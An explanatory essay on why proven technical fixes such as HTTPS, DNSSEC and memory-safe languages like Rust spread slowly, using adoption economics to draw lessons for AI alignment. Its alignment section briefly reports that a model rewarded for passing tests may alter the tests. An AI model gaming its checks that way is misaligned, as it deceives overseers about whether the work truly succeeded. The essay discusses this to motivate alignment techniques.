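# Why known technical fixes go unadopted and what this implies for AI alignment

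## What it takes for a working fix to be adopted

HTTPS and DNSSEC are internet security technologies from the mid-1990s. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and checks that the site is the one the user asked for. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the records of the Domain Name System, the directory that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, so that an attacker cannot plant a false address unnoticed. The browser company Netscape released the encryption protocol behind HTTPS in 1995, and the internet's standards body published the first DNSSEC standard in January 1997, according to *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), a history from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS covers 95 to 99% of the pages people load in Chrome. DNSSEC, however, protected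 only about 7% of domain names in 2025, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026).

Both are known fixes, meaning techniques that reduce a problem in real use, however few people use them. Adoption means routine use by those whose systems cause or carry the risk. Inventing the fix, writing a standard for it or promising to use it does not count. The gap between a known fix and its adoption matters for artificial intelligence because researchers are working on techniques to make AI systems do what people intend. A technique that works protects nobody until the companies that build the systems use it.

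### From invention to everyday use

*Environmental Policy and Technological Change* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2002) sets out the economist Joseph Schumpeter's three stages of technological change. Invention is the first development of a new product or process, innovation is its arrival on the market, and diffusion is its gradual spread among users. Most inventions never reach the market. For safety and security fixes, it is more useful to distinguish six stages: invention, proof that the fix works, a standard, a product, a default setting, and near-universal use.

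HTTPS had a standard and working products by the end of the 1990s, but in 2015 it still covered only 30 to 45% of Chrome page loads. The certificates that websites need for it were expensive until free ones made it a commodity, as APNIC recounts. HTTPS then came into wide use before Chrome made it the default. Chrome began asking every user's permission before opening an unencrypted connection only in October 2026. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that while much of the web was still unencrypted, any warning stronger than a "Not Secure" label would have spoiled ordinary browsing. DNSSEC also has a standard and products, but it stalled before becoming the default. A domain owner who wants it usually has to ask for it and then work through several manual steps with different companies.

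Other fixes have reached different stages of adoption. Programming languages that rule out a large class of memory errors have been available for decades, yet much of the world's core software is still written in older languages. Several substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals had been shown to work but did not become products until governments restricted the old chemicals, after which they were fully adopted. Many measures against carbon and methane emissions are commercially available, but few are defaults. Statistical watermarks that identify text as AI-written are in commercial use but lack a common standard. Training AI models to refuse dangerous requests became the default at leading AI companies within a few years. There is no settled standard for holding a model back until it is safe, and companies decide case by case.

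Slow spread is normal and isn't in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. Jaffe and colleagues review research on mechanical reapers, hybrid corn, steel furnaces and industrial robots, all of which spread gradually although they were economically superior to what they replaced. The share of users typically follows an S-shaped curve. This may be because a technology becomes worthwhile for some users years before others, or because people learn about it from those who already have it, as in an epidemic. In the epidemic model, the rate of spread is *βf*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share that has adopted and *β* measures how readily the technology passes from user to user. At 2% adoption this rate is about a thirteenth of what it is at 50%. A fix with a 7% share after five years could therefore be spreading normally, but the same share after almost thirty years needs further explanation.

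### The adoption condition

Underneath the curve lie individual decisions. An actor adopts a fix when

private benefit + gain from others' adoption + penalty avoided > cost.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) gave a formal version in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. In their model, each user *i* faces a fixed cost *c<sub>i</sub>*, receives a benefit *b<sub>i</sub>*(*A*) that depends on the set *A* of users who have adopted, and adopts once the benefit exceeds the cost. They count avoiding a fine as a further benefit, which is equivalent to the third term above. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), an Internet Architecture Board document, lists costs beyond the purchase price, such as staff training, operating tools, billing systems and legal costs.

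Suppose a fix costs a company 10 and is worth 4 to the company and 20 to other people. Adopting it would give society a net gain of 4 + 20 − 10 = 14, but the company would lose 6, so it refuses. It will adopt the fix if the cost falls below 4, if the penalty for refusing exceeds 6, or if other companies' adoption raises the fix's value to it by more than 6. A combination also works, such as a penalty of 4 and a gain of 3 from other companies' adoption.

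The people who would gain 20 could in principle pay the company 7 and still be 13 better off. Ozment and Schechter doubt that such deals happen often, because the gain is usually spread over many users. If 2,000 people share the 20, each gains 0.01, and none has much reason to organise the other 1,999.

A fix can be worth adopting, and its eventual adopters can believe that it is, while almost nobody has adopted it yet. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, stress that the choice is between adopting now and adopting later. The benefits arrive over years, but much of the cost comes at the start and can't be recovered. When the benefits are uncertain, waiting is itself valuable, so a sensible buyer holds off until the benefits exceed the cost by some margin.

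### Why private benefit falls short

The 20 in the example is an externality, a benefit (in other cases a cost) that falls on people other than the one who decides. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, compare an insecure computer to a polluting car, because the owner does not bear the full consequences. They cite the economist Hal Varian's observation about antivirus software around 2000. A consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping a hard disk, but had much less reason to pay for protection against the typical virus of the time, which used the computer to attack somebody else's website.

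Free riding is the same problem from the beneficiary's side. It means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing, as when parents skip their child's vaccination because the other children at school have had theirs. A network effect is different because adopting becomes more valuable as more people adopt, as with the telephone, and those who stay out miss the gain.

The distinction determines which remedies work. Suppose that adopting a fix costs each of 100 users $10 and brings each a private benefit of $4, plus $0.10 for every other adopter. If everyone adopts, each user receives $4 + $9.90 = $13.90 and ends up $3.90 ahead. The first adopter would receive only $4 and lose $6, so nobody goes first. Adopting becomes worthwhile once 61 others have adopted, when the benefit reaches $10.10. A government could therefore require 61 users to adopt and let the other 39 follow voluntarily,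 which is the argument for what Ozment and Schechter call a partial mandate. A partial mandate does much less against free riding, because the holdouts already enjoy what the others provide, and adopting would still leave them $6 worse off however many others had adopted.

Some fixes can spread before reaching a tipping point because they are useful within a single organisation. Anderson and Moore give the examples of SSH and IPsec, two protocols for secure connections that a firm could adopt for internal use without waiting for other firms. Fax machines spread in the same way, since companies first bought them to link their own offices.

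In a split incentive, one party pays for the fix and another gets the benefit. Resources' *Sizing Up the Energy Efficiency Gap* gives the example of a landlord who buys an efficient boiler while the tenant, who pays the heating bill, gets the savings. Shifting a loss onto somebody else can also make a company's spending less effective. Banks in the United States generally had to refund customers for card fraud unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could mostly avoid refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff growing careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

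The installed base is the equipment, code and skills already in use, which a new technique must replace or work with. It raises the cost of adopting a fix, and it grows while people wait. In 2012 engineers proposed publishing websites' encryption keys through DNSSEC, which would have eliminated the need for companies that issue certificates. APNIC judges that the design might have succeeded in the mid-1990s. By 2021 the certificate companies were so entrenched that the cost of switching seemed too high.

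The last obstacle is unobservable quality. When buyers cannot check a property before they buy, sellers earn little by providing it. The economist George Akerlof introduced this argument in a 1970 paper on used cars, which Anderson and Moore retell with numbers. In their example, a town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which are which, but buyers do not, so a buyer might offer the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars would lose $500 by selling at that price, so they don't sell. Only lemons remain, and the price drops to about $1,000. Buyers would have paid $2,000 for a good car, but no seller could prove that a car was good.

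Anderson and Moore argue that software security works in much the same way. A vendor can claim that a product is secure, but the buyer has no reason to believe it and so no reason to pay extra. Often the vendor does not know either, which makes the problem harder than in the used-car market, where an honest seller could at least tell the buyer whether the car is good. Internet infrastructure has the same problem. In *Is Infrastructure Security an Internet Market Failure?*, Huston suggests that uptake of DNSSEC is low partly because companies that host domain names cannot charge customers more for adding it.

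### When refusing the fix is sensible

All of this assumes that the fix is as good as its advocates say. It may have been less effective or more expensive than they claimed, and those who refused it may have been right. If the true cost in the example above is 25 instead of 10, society loses 1 when the company adopts the fix. The company refuses at either cost, so an outsider cannot tell from the refusal alone which cost is the real one. The same problem arises if the cost is 10 but the benefit to others is 5 instead of 20, since society would again lose 1 from adoption.

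Economists have argued for decades about why many people don't buy insulation and efficient appliances that seem to save their buyers money. *Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap* (Gerarden, Newell and Stavins, 2017) sorts the possible explanations into market failures, quirks of behaviour, and errors in the models and measurements that made the purchases look profitable. *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2012) reviews the evidence and concludes that the profitable investments people pass up are on average much smaller than engineering studies suggest. Errors can also make efficiency look less worthwhile than it is. ACEEE, an energy-efficiency advocacy group, objected in *Comments on Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?* that Allcott and Greenstone mentioned the comfort of warmer, less draughty homes but left it out of their calculation.

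APNIC offers two explanations for DNSSEC's partial adoption. One is an externality, since operators who sign and check addresses bear costs while others benefit. The other is that the encryption in HTTPS already provides a more useful check. It shows whether the user has reached the right website, by whatever route, whereas DNSSEC shows only that the address was genuine. Huston judges that a partly deployed DNSSEC adds no value for an application that already uses this encryption. A fix's private benefit therefore depends on what else is available, and an alternative that arrives first can remove most of it.

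The results of adopting a fix, including what it cost, what broke and whether the promised benefit appeared, are better evidence of its value than a refusal to adopt it. Adoption under threat of a fine is weaker evidence, since a large enough fine will get a bad fix adopted as well as a good one. Thaler warns that wishful thinking can mislead people who analyze others' incentives, and advocates of a fix are the most exposed to it.

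Companies sometimes fail to adopt a working fix because they haven't paid attention to it. Before Chrome changed its default, Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page visits. For many of them, switching to HTTPS was not especially hard. They had simply not given it attention until the maker of a dominant browser set a deadline.

### AI alignment and the alignment tax

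AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and of checking that it does. The problem arises because developers train a modern AI model on large amounts of data and reinforce outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the model can learn to score well in ways that nobody wanted. For instance, a model rewarded when a program passes its tests may alter the tests. An alignment technique is a method for preventing or detecting such outcomes. A safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, limits the harm a model can do without necessarily changing the model's aims. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If the unaligned version takes ten months to build, and the aligned version takes twelve and is slightly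 worse at programming, the tax is two months plus the lost programming skill. In the adoption condition, the tax counts as a cost. A company that faces no tax needs only a small benefit of its own to adopt the technique, but if the tax is substantial, the decision depends on how much of the benefit goes to the company and how much to everyone else.

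## Memory-safe programming languages

Programmers have written most operating systems, web browsers and device firmware in C and C++. Both languages leave the programmer to manage memory, and a mistake in doing so can let an attacker take control of a machine. In 2019 such mistakes accounted for 76% of the security vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone operating system, and Google puts the industry norm at about 70%. Languages that prevent nearly all of these mistakes have existed since before C.

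### Memory errors and how to prevent them

Suppose a C program stores each user as eight characters for a name, followed by one that marks administrators:

```c
struct user {
    char name[8];
    char is_admin;
};
```

If the program copies what a visitor types into `name` without checking its length, a visitor who types nine characters overwrites `is_admin` with the ninth. Any value other than zero counts as "yes", so the visitor becomes an administrator. This error is called a buffer overflow. In another common error, called use after free, a program gives back the memory that held a closed document but keeps the address. If the system reuses that memory for an image downloaded from an attacker, the program treats the attacker's bytes as its own document when it next follows the old address.

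Java, Python and Go prevent overflows by checking each access against the length of the buffer. They prevent use after free with a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees memory only when the program can no longer reach it. The collector uses processor time and memory and can pause the program at inconvenient times, so few engineers would write a device driver in Java.

Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, also checks lengths but has no garbage collector. Each piece of data has one owner, and the compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine instructions) adds code that frees the data when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow a reference to the data, but no reference may outlast the owner, and while one part of the program can change the data, no other part may hold a reference to it. For example, when a list outgrows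 its space, the program moves it somewhere larger and frees the old space. In C++, a saved reference to the first item would then point at freed memory. The Rust compiler rejects a program that would use such a reference.

Some low-level work, such as controlling hardware or calling C code, can't follow these rules. Programmers put it in blocks marked `unsafe`, where they take responsibility for what the compiler cannot check. Rust also doesn't prevent logic errors, such as checking the wrong person's password. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, warned against expecting Rust to fix every bug, as Campos Ortiz reports in *Linus Torvalds, creador de Linux, advierte sobre los límites de Rust* (2026).

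### Why C and C++ lasted

The length of the delay depends on the software. Lisp had garbage collection by about 1960, more than a decade before C, and Java brought it into ordinary business programming in 1995. A company writing a payroll system has therefore had good safe languages to choose from for decades, but operating systems and browsers need C's speed and direct control over memory. Ada offered much of this from the 1980s but found few users outside defence and aerospace. Vander Stoep (2025) writes in *Rust in Android* that even at Google, Java and Kotlin complement the low-level languages and can't replace them. Rust was the first popular memory-safe alternative to C for this kind of software, so the delay that needs explaining is closer to ten years than to fifty.

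Adoption is slow largely because so much existing code is written in unsafe languages. When the Android Open Source Project wrote *Memory unsafety*, C, C++ and assembly made up over 70% of Android's own code, and about half the apps in Google's Play Store contained code in these languages. The project judged that rewriting all of the platform's unsafe code in Rust "isn't feasible". New Rust code therefore has to work with old C++ code, and the Rust compiler can't guarantee memory safety where the two connect. Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 and built tools to make such connections safer and easier. Programmers also need time to learn Rust. Its advantage over C++ in code review grew sharply at Google between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep guesses that this was because the Android team had become better at Rust.

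Vendors also have less incentive to adopt memory-safe languages because most of the loss from an exploited memory error falls on their customers, and software licences usually disclaim liability for it. Customers can't observe memory safety, so vendors have trouble charging more for it.

Memory errors do harm the vendor, however. The Android project attributes millions of user-visible crashes to them, and each security patch costs money to write, test and distribute. A company can reduce both the crashes and the patching costs by using Rust in its own products, even if no other company does. Under the adoption condition, Rust therefore has two advantages that DNSSEC lacks: a sizeable private benefit and little need for a network effect.

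### How Android cut its memory errors

Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep reports a share below 20% in 2025. Google found that the number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not shrink merely because other kinds of bug became more common. Google projected 36 memory vulnerabilities for all of 2024.

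Most of Android's code was still written in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, but memory-safety errors fell because they cluster in new and recently changed code. Google cites a 2022 study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who measured how long vulnerabilities survive in open-source software and found that the number remaining declines roughly exponentially as people discover and fix them.

Suppose a system contains 1,000 undiscovered memory bugs and that half of those remaining are found and fixed every 2.5 years. If developers add no new ones, the number left after *t* years is

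1,000 × (1/2)<sup>*t*/2.5</sup>,

which gives 500 after two and a half years, 250 after five and about 63 after ten. If developers instead keep adding about 277 bugs a year, the total stays at 1,000 indefinitely, because new bugs arrive as fast as people fix old ones. Cutting the additions by half would bring the total down to 625 after five years.

The half-life of 2.5 years in the example is an assumption. Google's own simulation used an average bug lifetime of 2.5 years, which corresponds to a half-life of about 1.7 years and would leave 135 of the 1,000 bugs after five years. Bugs lasted longer in the open-source study. Google calculates that five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code if it uses the study's lifetimes, which would leave 294 bugs. If it uses the lifetimes seen in Android and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the old code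 has 7.4 times fewer, which would again leave 135.

These figures also show why rewriting old code first would be a poor use of effort. Replacing five-year-old C++ with Rust removes only between a seventh and a third as many bugs per line as writing new code in Rust prevents. Google simulated a codebase that doubles every six years, with a ten-year shift to safe languages. Memory vulnerabilities fell steeply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing.

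The decline depends on people continuing to look for bugs. Errors remain in an old library that nobody maintains, and on a phone that no longer receives updates, even after somebody has written the fix for the phone.

### Rust against C++ at Google

By 2025 Google's Android developers were adding about as much new Rust as new C++, which allowed Vander Stoep to compare changes of similar size in the two languages. The comparison covered only changes by these developers, many of whom worked in both languages. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, developers rolled back (withdrew after submitting) Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

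If these differences are due to the language, Rust saves enough labour to cover the cost of adopting it, and customers get the security as a by-product. But the comparison can't quite establish that the language is the cause, because tasks weren't randomly assigned to languages and Vander Stoep mentions no adjustment for the age or difficulty of the component being changed. C++ changes may more often touch old, tangled parts of the system, where any change is more likely to go wrong. The data also come from a single company, Google, which reported them itself and has more money for tools and training than most.

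The difference in security is far larger. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. That is a factor of 5,000, which Vander Stoep reports more cautiously as "more than 1000x".

The rate for Rust is uncertain because it is based on one bug, but a few more bugs would hardly change the comparison. The larger problem is that the Rust code is young, while people have been finding bugs in Android's C and C++ for many years. Even if the Rust code contained 49 more undiscovered memory bugs, its rate would be 10 per million lines, still a hundred times lower than the historical rate for C and C++.

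The one bug was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading image files, and Google caught it before any public release. It occurred in `unsafe` Rust, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Some critics suspect that such code is at least as dangerous as C. If it were as dangerous as C, one would expect about 200 memory vulnerabilities in those 200,000 or so lines. Vander Stoep suggests that programmers keep unsafe blocks small and review them more carefully, and that many of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

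### Hardening the old code instead

Switching languages does not at first protect the C and C++ code already on people's devices. Engineers can instead make that code harder to exploit by adding length checks to C++'s standard building blocks, testing programs with large numbers of random inputs, and using a hardened allocator, which is a version of the software that assigns memory with extra safeguards. Newer Arm processors also support memory tagging, which gives each block of memory and each address pointing to it one of 16 tags. The processor stops the program if the two tags don't match. When tags are random, an access to the wrong block goes undetected about one time in 16.

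The CrabbyAVIF bug, which Rust did not prevent, is evidence for hardening, an older kind of defence. Android's standard allocator, Scudo, places inaccessible zones around large blocks of memory. The overflow would have hit one and crashed the program before an attacker could exploit it.

Google objects that hardening is a burden every year, because run-time checks slow programs down and engineers have to keep running tests and sorting through the results. Researchers still find vulnerabilities in code that has gone through extensive random testing, whereas a Rust compiler rejects most memory errors before the programmer shares the code. It is unclear from Android's record how much each approach contributed, because Google pursued both at once. Memory errors fell faster than Google's simulation predicted, and Google suggests that its work on the old code may be the reason. The Android project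 treats the two approaches as complementary. That seems right for a company with a large product in C++, since hardening protects its existing code while Rust prevents most new memory errors.

### Rust in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on Android phones and most web servers. Its developers accepted Rust in version 6.1, released in 2022, as an experiment to find out whether the language's benefits justified the extra work.

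The experiment nearly failed over direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device such as a disk controller move data to and from memory without involving the processor. Drivers written in Rust needed a layer of Rust code to use the kernel's DMA functions. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained those functions, refused to accept this layer because he thought a kernel in two languages would be harder to maintain. Corbet wrote in *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping* (2025) that his refusal could hold up the entire Rust project. In February 2025 Torvalds made clear that he would override Hellwig. His position was that maintainers were free to ignore Rust, but that those who did could not decide how other people's Rust code used their C code. Hellwig gave up the DMA role, and two well-known developers who were only partly involved in the dispute left Linux development. Leemhuis, in *Rust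 DMA dispute in the Linux kernel*, considers the dispute ordinary and thinks it drew attention because Linux developers argue in public.

Hellwig's position makes economic sense even if Rust is good for Linux. Driver authors and users get most of the benefit, while C maintainers face extra work whenever their changes break Rust code. This is a split incentive, and the maintainers, who stood to lose, had a veto until Torvalds used his greater authority to remove it. A project without someone in his position might have remained deadlocked.

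In December 2025 the kernel's senior developers decided that Rust was no longer experimental in Linux. Ojeda (2025), who leads the Rust project within Linux, recorded the decision in a change titled *rust*. Ojeda noted that Rust was already running in the kernels of millions of Android devices, but warned that some combinations of compilers were still experimental. Ojeda also hoped the decision would persuade companies to give their kernel developers time to learn Rust.

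C remains the Linux kernel's main language. In a reader comment, *No resistance to change?* (2025), patrick_g quoted a report that the kernel's graphics section was "about a year away" from refusing new drivers written in C. Another reader replied that Rust would become unavoidable only once a core part of the kernel depended on it, since until then people can leave out the drivers that use it. Developers continue to write new Rust drivers. Whittaker's *Rust-Powered RAM Disks Move Closer to the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes one, still a proposal in November 2026, that uses part of a computer's memory as a disk and prevents the conflicting reads and writes that its C counterpart allows.

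### Government pressure

*The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) urged senior executives at every software manufacturer to publish a plan for eliminating memory vulnerabilities from their products. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released it that December with the National Security Agency, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Addressing executives made sense because changing programming languages takes years of spending on training and tools, which individual programmers can't authorise.

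The following year, US agencies said that manufacturers with products in unsafe languages should have a roadmap by January 1, 2026, show how it would reduce vulnerabilities, and make a "reasonable effort" to follow it, according to TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*. The guidance was less strict than the headline suggests, because a company could keep selling C++ software if it had a credible plan to deal with the most important parts first.

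The agencies set no penalty for companies that had no roadmap by January 2026, and CISA (2025) described the guidance as voluntary when it announced a revised version. There appears to be no public count of how many companies published a roadmap, so it is hard to say whether the request changed anything. Google had begun its own shift about four years before the first appeal.

Voluntary guidance can still matter if courts or lawmakers later treat it as the standard of reasonable care. Livesay reported in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (2025) that stakeholders saw the guide as a possible starting point for holding software companies liable for insecure products. Liability would shift some of the customers' losses onto the vendor, which a request for a roadmap does not do. The same approach could apply to AI companies.

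### How AI changes the cost

AI could make old code much cheaper to deal with, either by translating it into a memory-safe language or by proving that it is already safe.

Translating C into Rust is hard because C code doesn't record which part of a program owns a piece of data. A translator has to work that out from how the program behaves. A line-by-line translation would carry the old pointers over into `unsafe` blocks and gain little safety. Somebody also has to check that the new program does the same as the old one. Theorem, a company that builds AI tools for checking software, has shown that AI can do both the translation and the checking for proof languages. It used AI to translate 1,276 problems from Rocq to Lean, two languages for writing proofs that a computer can check, and proved each translation equivalent to the original. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs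 before they ship* gives the company's estimate that this would have taken about 2.7 person-years by hand. However, proof languages have precise rules, while C programs often depend on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

Proving old code safe avoids the need to translate it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can rule out crashes only on the inputs it tries. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into mathematical statements, each asserting that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every possible input under 64 megabytes. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs,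 and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that Claude also patched bugs it found. By comparison, experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel.

AI is well suited to writing proofs because, as Kleppmann pointed out in *Prediction* (2025), a proof checker rejects any invalid step and the AI can try again. Kleppmann expected cheap proofs to change the economics of verification, and would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review that code.

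The proofs cover 239 specific entry points into the 123 libraries, so they do not rule out memory errors in every use. They also assume a simplified, single-threaded computer with a RISC-V processor, a design far less common in PCs and servers than x86. Eight days later, the security firm Zellic, working with V12, published a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that because the method works on the finished machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler, and it can handle programs written in many languages.

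A proof is also only as useful as the statement it proves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Memory safety is an easier case because nearly every program should meet the same short requirement, which is to access only the memory it is allowed to use. Nobody has an equally short requirement for an AI system that does what its users intend.

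Maintainers would also have to update a proof whenever they change the code it covers. If AI makes that easy enough to do for every release, they could keep their C code and rule out memory errors in the parts they prove, without learning Rust. The security case for switching to Rust would then be weaker, and the overall case would depend more on the reductions in code review and rollbacks that Google measured.

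## DNSSEC: signed internet addresses

Unlike Rust, DNSSEC does little for its adopters until other people check the signatures, which partly explains its slow spread. Its critics offer a simpler explanation, that most domain owners don't need it.

### How a signed lookup works

Before a browser can connect to www.example.com, it needs the site's numerical address. It sends the name to a resolver, a server usually run by the user's internet provider or a company such as Cloudflare. The resolver finds the address and keeps a copy for a while so it can answer later requests for it faster.

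According to APNIC, a researcher reported in 1990 that attackers could exploit these copies. If an attacker gets a false address for a name into a resolver's store, everyone who then looks up that name there reaches the wrong machine and can't tell. An attacker on the network path can also intercept a query and send back a false answer. APNIC's *DNSSEC validation revisited* (2020) notes that such interception happens all the time, often for state censorship.

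DNSSEC lets the resolver check each answer. The Domain Name System is a tree of zones, with the root at the top, then top-level domains such as .com and .de, then domains such as example.com. Each zone's operator signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The zone above publishes a signed fingerprint of that public key. Resolvers come with the root's public key already installed. If every zone on the way uses DNSSEC, the lookup goes like this:

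1. The resolver asks a root server where to find .com. The reply includes a fingerprint of .com's key, and the resolver checks the root's signature on it.
2. The resolver asks a .com server where to find example.com. It fetches .com's key, confirms that it matches the fingerprint, and uses it to check the signature on a fingerprint of example.com's key.
3. The resolver asks example.com's server for the address of www.example.com and checks the key and the signature in the same way.
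4. If every check succeeds, the resolver sends the address to the browser. If one fails, it returns an error and the user can't reach the site.

An attacker who lacks example.com's private key can't sign a false address. The attacker also can't pretend that example.com doesn't use DNSSEC, because the .com zone contains signed proof of which domains have no fingerprint. Resolvers can therefore reject unsigned answers from domains that use DNSSEC while still accepting them from domains that don't.

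Four parties must act for this to work. The registry, which runs a top-level domain, must sign its zone and publish the fingerprints. The domain owner, or the company that hosts the owner's records, must create keys, sign the records and replace the keys periodically. The registrar, which sold the name, must pass the owner's fingerprint to the registry because the owner can't send it directly. The resolver's operator must turn on checking, called validation. Even then, the protection normally ends at the resolver. Ptacek and Ptacek (2015) object in *Against DNSSEC* that an attacker in a coffee shop can still forge the last reply, between the resolver and the customer's laptop.

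### What the adoption figures measure

In 2025, validation stood at 36% and secure delegation at 7%. *Some DNSSEC Measurements* (Huston, 2025) explains that APNIC's validation figure counts users whose resolvers validate, not resolvers or signed domains. Secure delegation is the share of domains with a fingerprint in the zone above. Other measurements are close to these. *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (Qrator, 2026) put validation at about 35% in March 2026, and Whisper Security found that 4.7% of 209 million domains were secured. Whisper Security's count leaves out country domains such as .de and .nl, several of which have higher rates of signing.

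Neither figure is directly comparable with the roughly 95% for HTTPS, which measures web traffic and so gives busy sites more weight. In 2024 APNIC made a rough estimate for DNSSEC that was also weighted by use. About 3.2% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed names, and a third of users had validating resolvers, so DNSSEC protected around 1% of lookups. *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) reports that the signed share of queries had reached 10.36% by September 2026. Multiplying that by the 36% validation rate gives about 3.7% of lookups, but the signed share is volatile, and half of an earlier jump had just reversed.

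TechnologyChecker also reports that only 0.54% of queries were "validated end to end". This figure understates how much protection users have, because it depends on their own software asking for DNSSEC data, while Cloudflare's resolver validates for all its users. By any of these measures, DNSSEC is far behind HTTPS. One reason is that the most heavily used names, including those of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, were all unsigned in 2024.

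### Why each side waits for the other

Suppose signing a domain would be worth 10 a year to its owner if every user's resolver validated signatures. If only 36% of users have validating resolvers, signing is worth 3.6. If it costs 5, the owner will not sign until more than 50% of users have them. A resolver operator's benefit depends in turn on how many domains are signed. If validation would be worth 10 to an operator when every domain is signed, it is worth 0.7 when 7% are, so even a cost of 1 is too high. Both would benefit if everyone adopted DNSSEC, but neither gains by adopting first.

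Owners differ in how much they have at stake. A bank that values full protection at 20 gets 7.2 from signing and should sign now. Ramil Mastiyev's survey of 905 domains, in CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* (2026), roughly fits this pattern. It found DNSSEC on 33.8% of government domains outside the US mandate and 25.3% of financial ones, but on only 7.2% of news sites and 2.9% of sports brands. The largest cloud companies, which have some of the world's best DNS engineers, reached 20.4%. Mastiyev's own explanation is that governments treat signing as routine maintenance, while apparently no one at sports brands is responsible for it.

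The example fits resolvers less well, since validation is much more common than signing, probably because a few large operators decide for millions of people. When the Dutch provider KPN turned on validation, it covered 30 to 40% of the country's internet users at once, according to *Half of all Dutch internet users now have DNSSEC-validating resolvers* by SIDN, the registry for .nl. The benefit to an owner depends on the validation rate among the owner's own visitors. SIDN listed rates of 75% for Luxembourg and 19% for Austria. Signing would then be worth 7.5 to a shop with only Luxembourg customers and 1.9 to one with only Austrian customers.

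### Ozment and Schechter's six approaches

Ozment and Schechter described six ways to get a security protocol past this point, and considered how each might apply to DNSSEC in 2006.

| Approach | How it works | Application to DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Everyone has to adopt or pay a penalty | Not viable, since the US government could not impose it abroad |
| Partial mandate | Enough users have to adopt to make it worthwhile for the rest | US federal agencies, and perhaps banks |
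| Bundling | The protocol comes with something that early adopters want | A record telling browsers to use only HTTPS for a site |
| Adoption within an organisation | Most of the benefit arises inside one organisation | Distributing employees' email encryption keys |
| Coordination | A group agrees to adopt together | A consortium of financial companies |
| Subsidy | Somebody else pays part of the cost | US government money for open-source DNSSEC software |

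They expected mandates, bundling and subsidies together to be enough for widespread adoption "by those who would benefit from it", but weren't sure how quickly. That qualification makes the forecast hard to refute, though most readers would have taken it to mean more than 7% adoption after two decades.

Mandates worked where they applied. Huston (2023), in *To DNSSEC or Not to DNSSEC*, notes that generic top-level domains and the US government have to use DNSSEC. Lewis (2024), in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, cites estimates that over 90% of the root, top-level and other infrastructure zones are signed, compared with under 10% of the domains below them. The mandates did not lead most other domain owners to sign, and the two-sided example suggests why. When a government agency signs its domain, the value a shop gets from signing stays at 3.6, because that value depends on how many resolvers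 validate. A mandate for domain owners can make validation more attractive, but other owners benefit only if more resolver operators then start validating.

Bundling DNSSEC with new services could have given people a reason to adopt it, but few designers wanted a new service to depend on something so rare. Encrypted Client Hello, for example, hides the name of the site a user is visiting and needs a trustworthy way to deliver an encryption key through the DNS. DNSSEC would be the obvious choice, but APNIC reports that the draft standard goes to some effort to show that there are alternatives.

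### Discounts, free signing and automation

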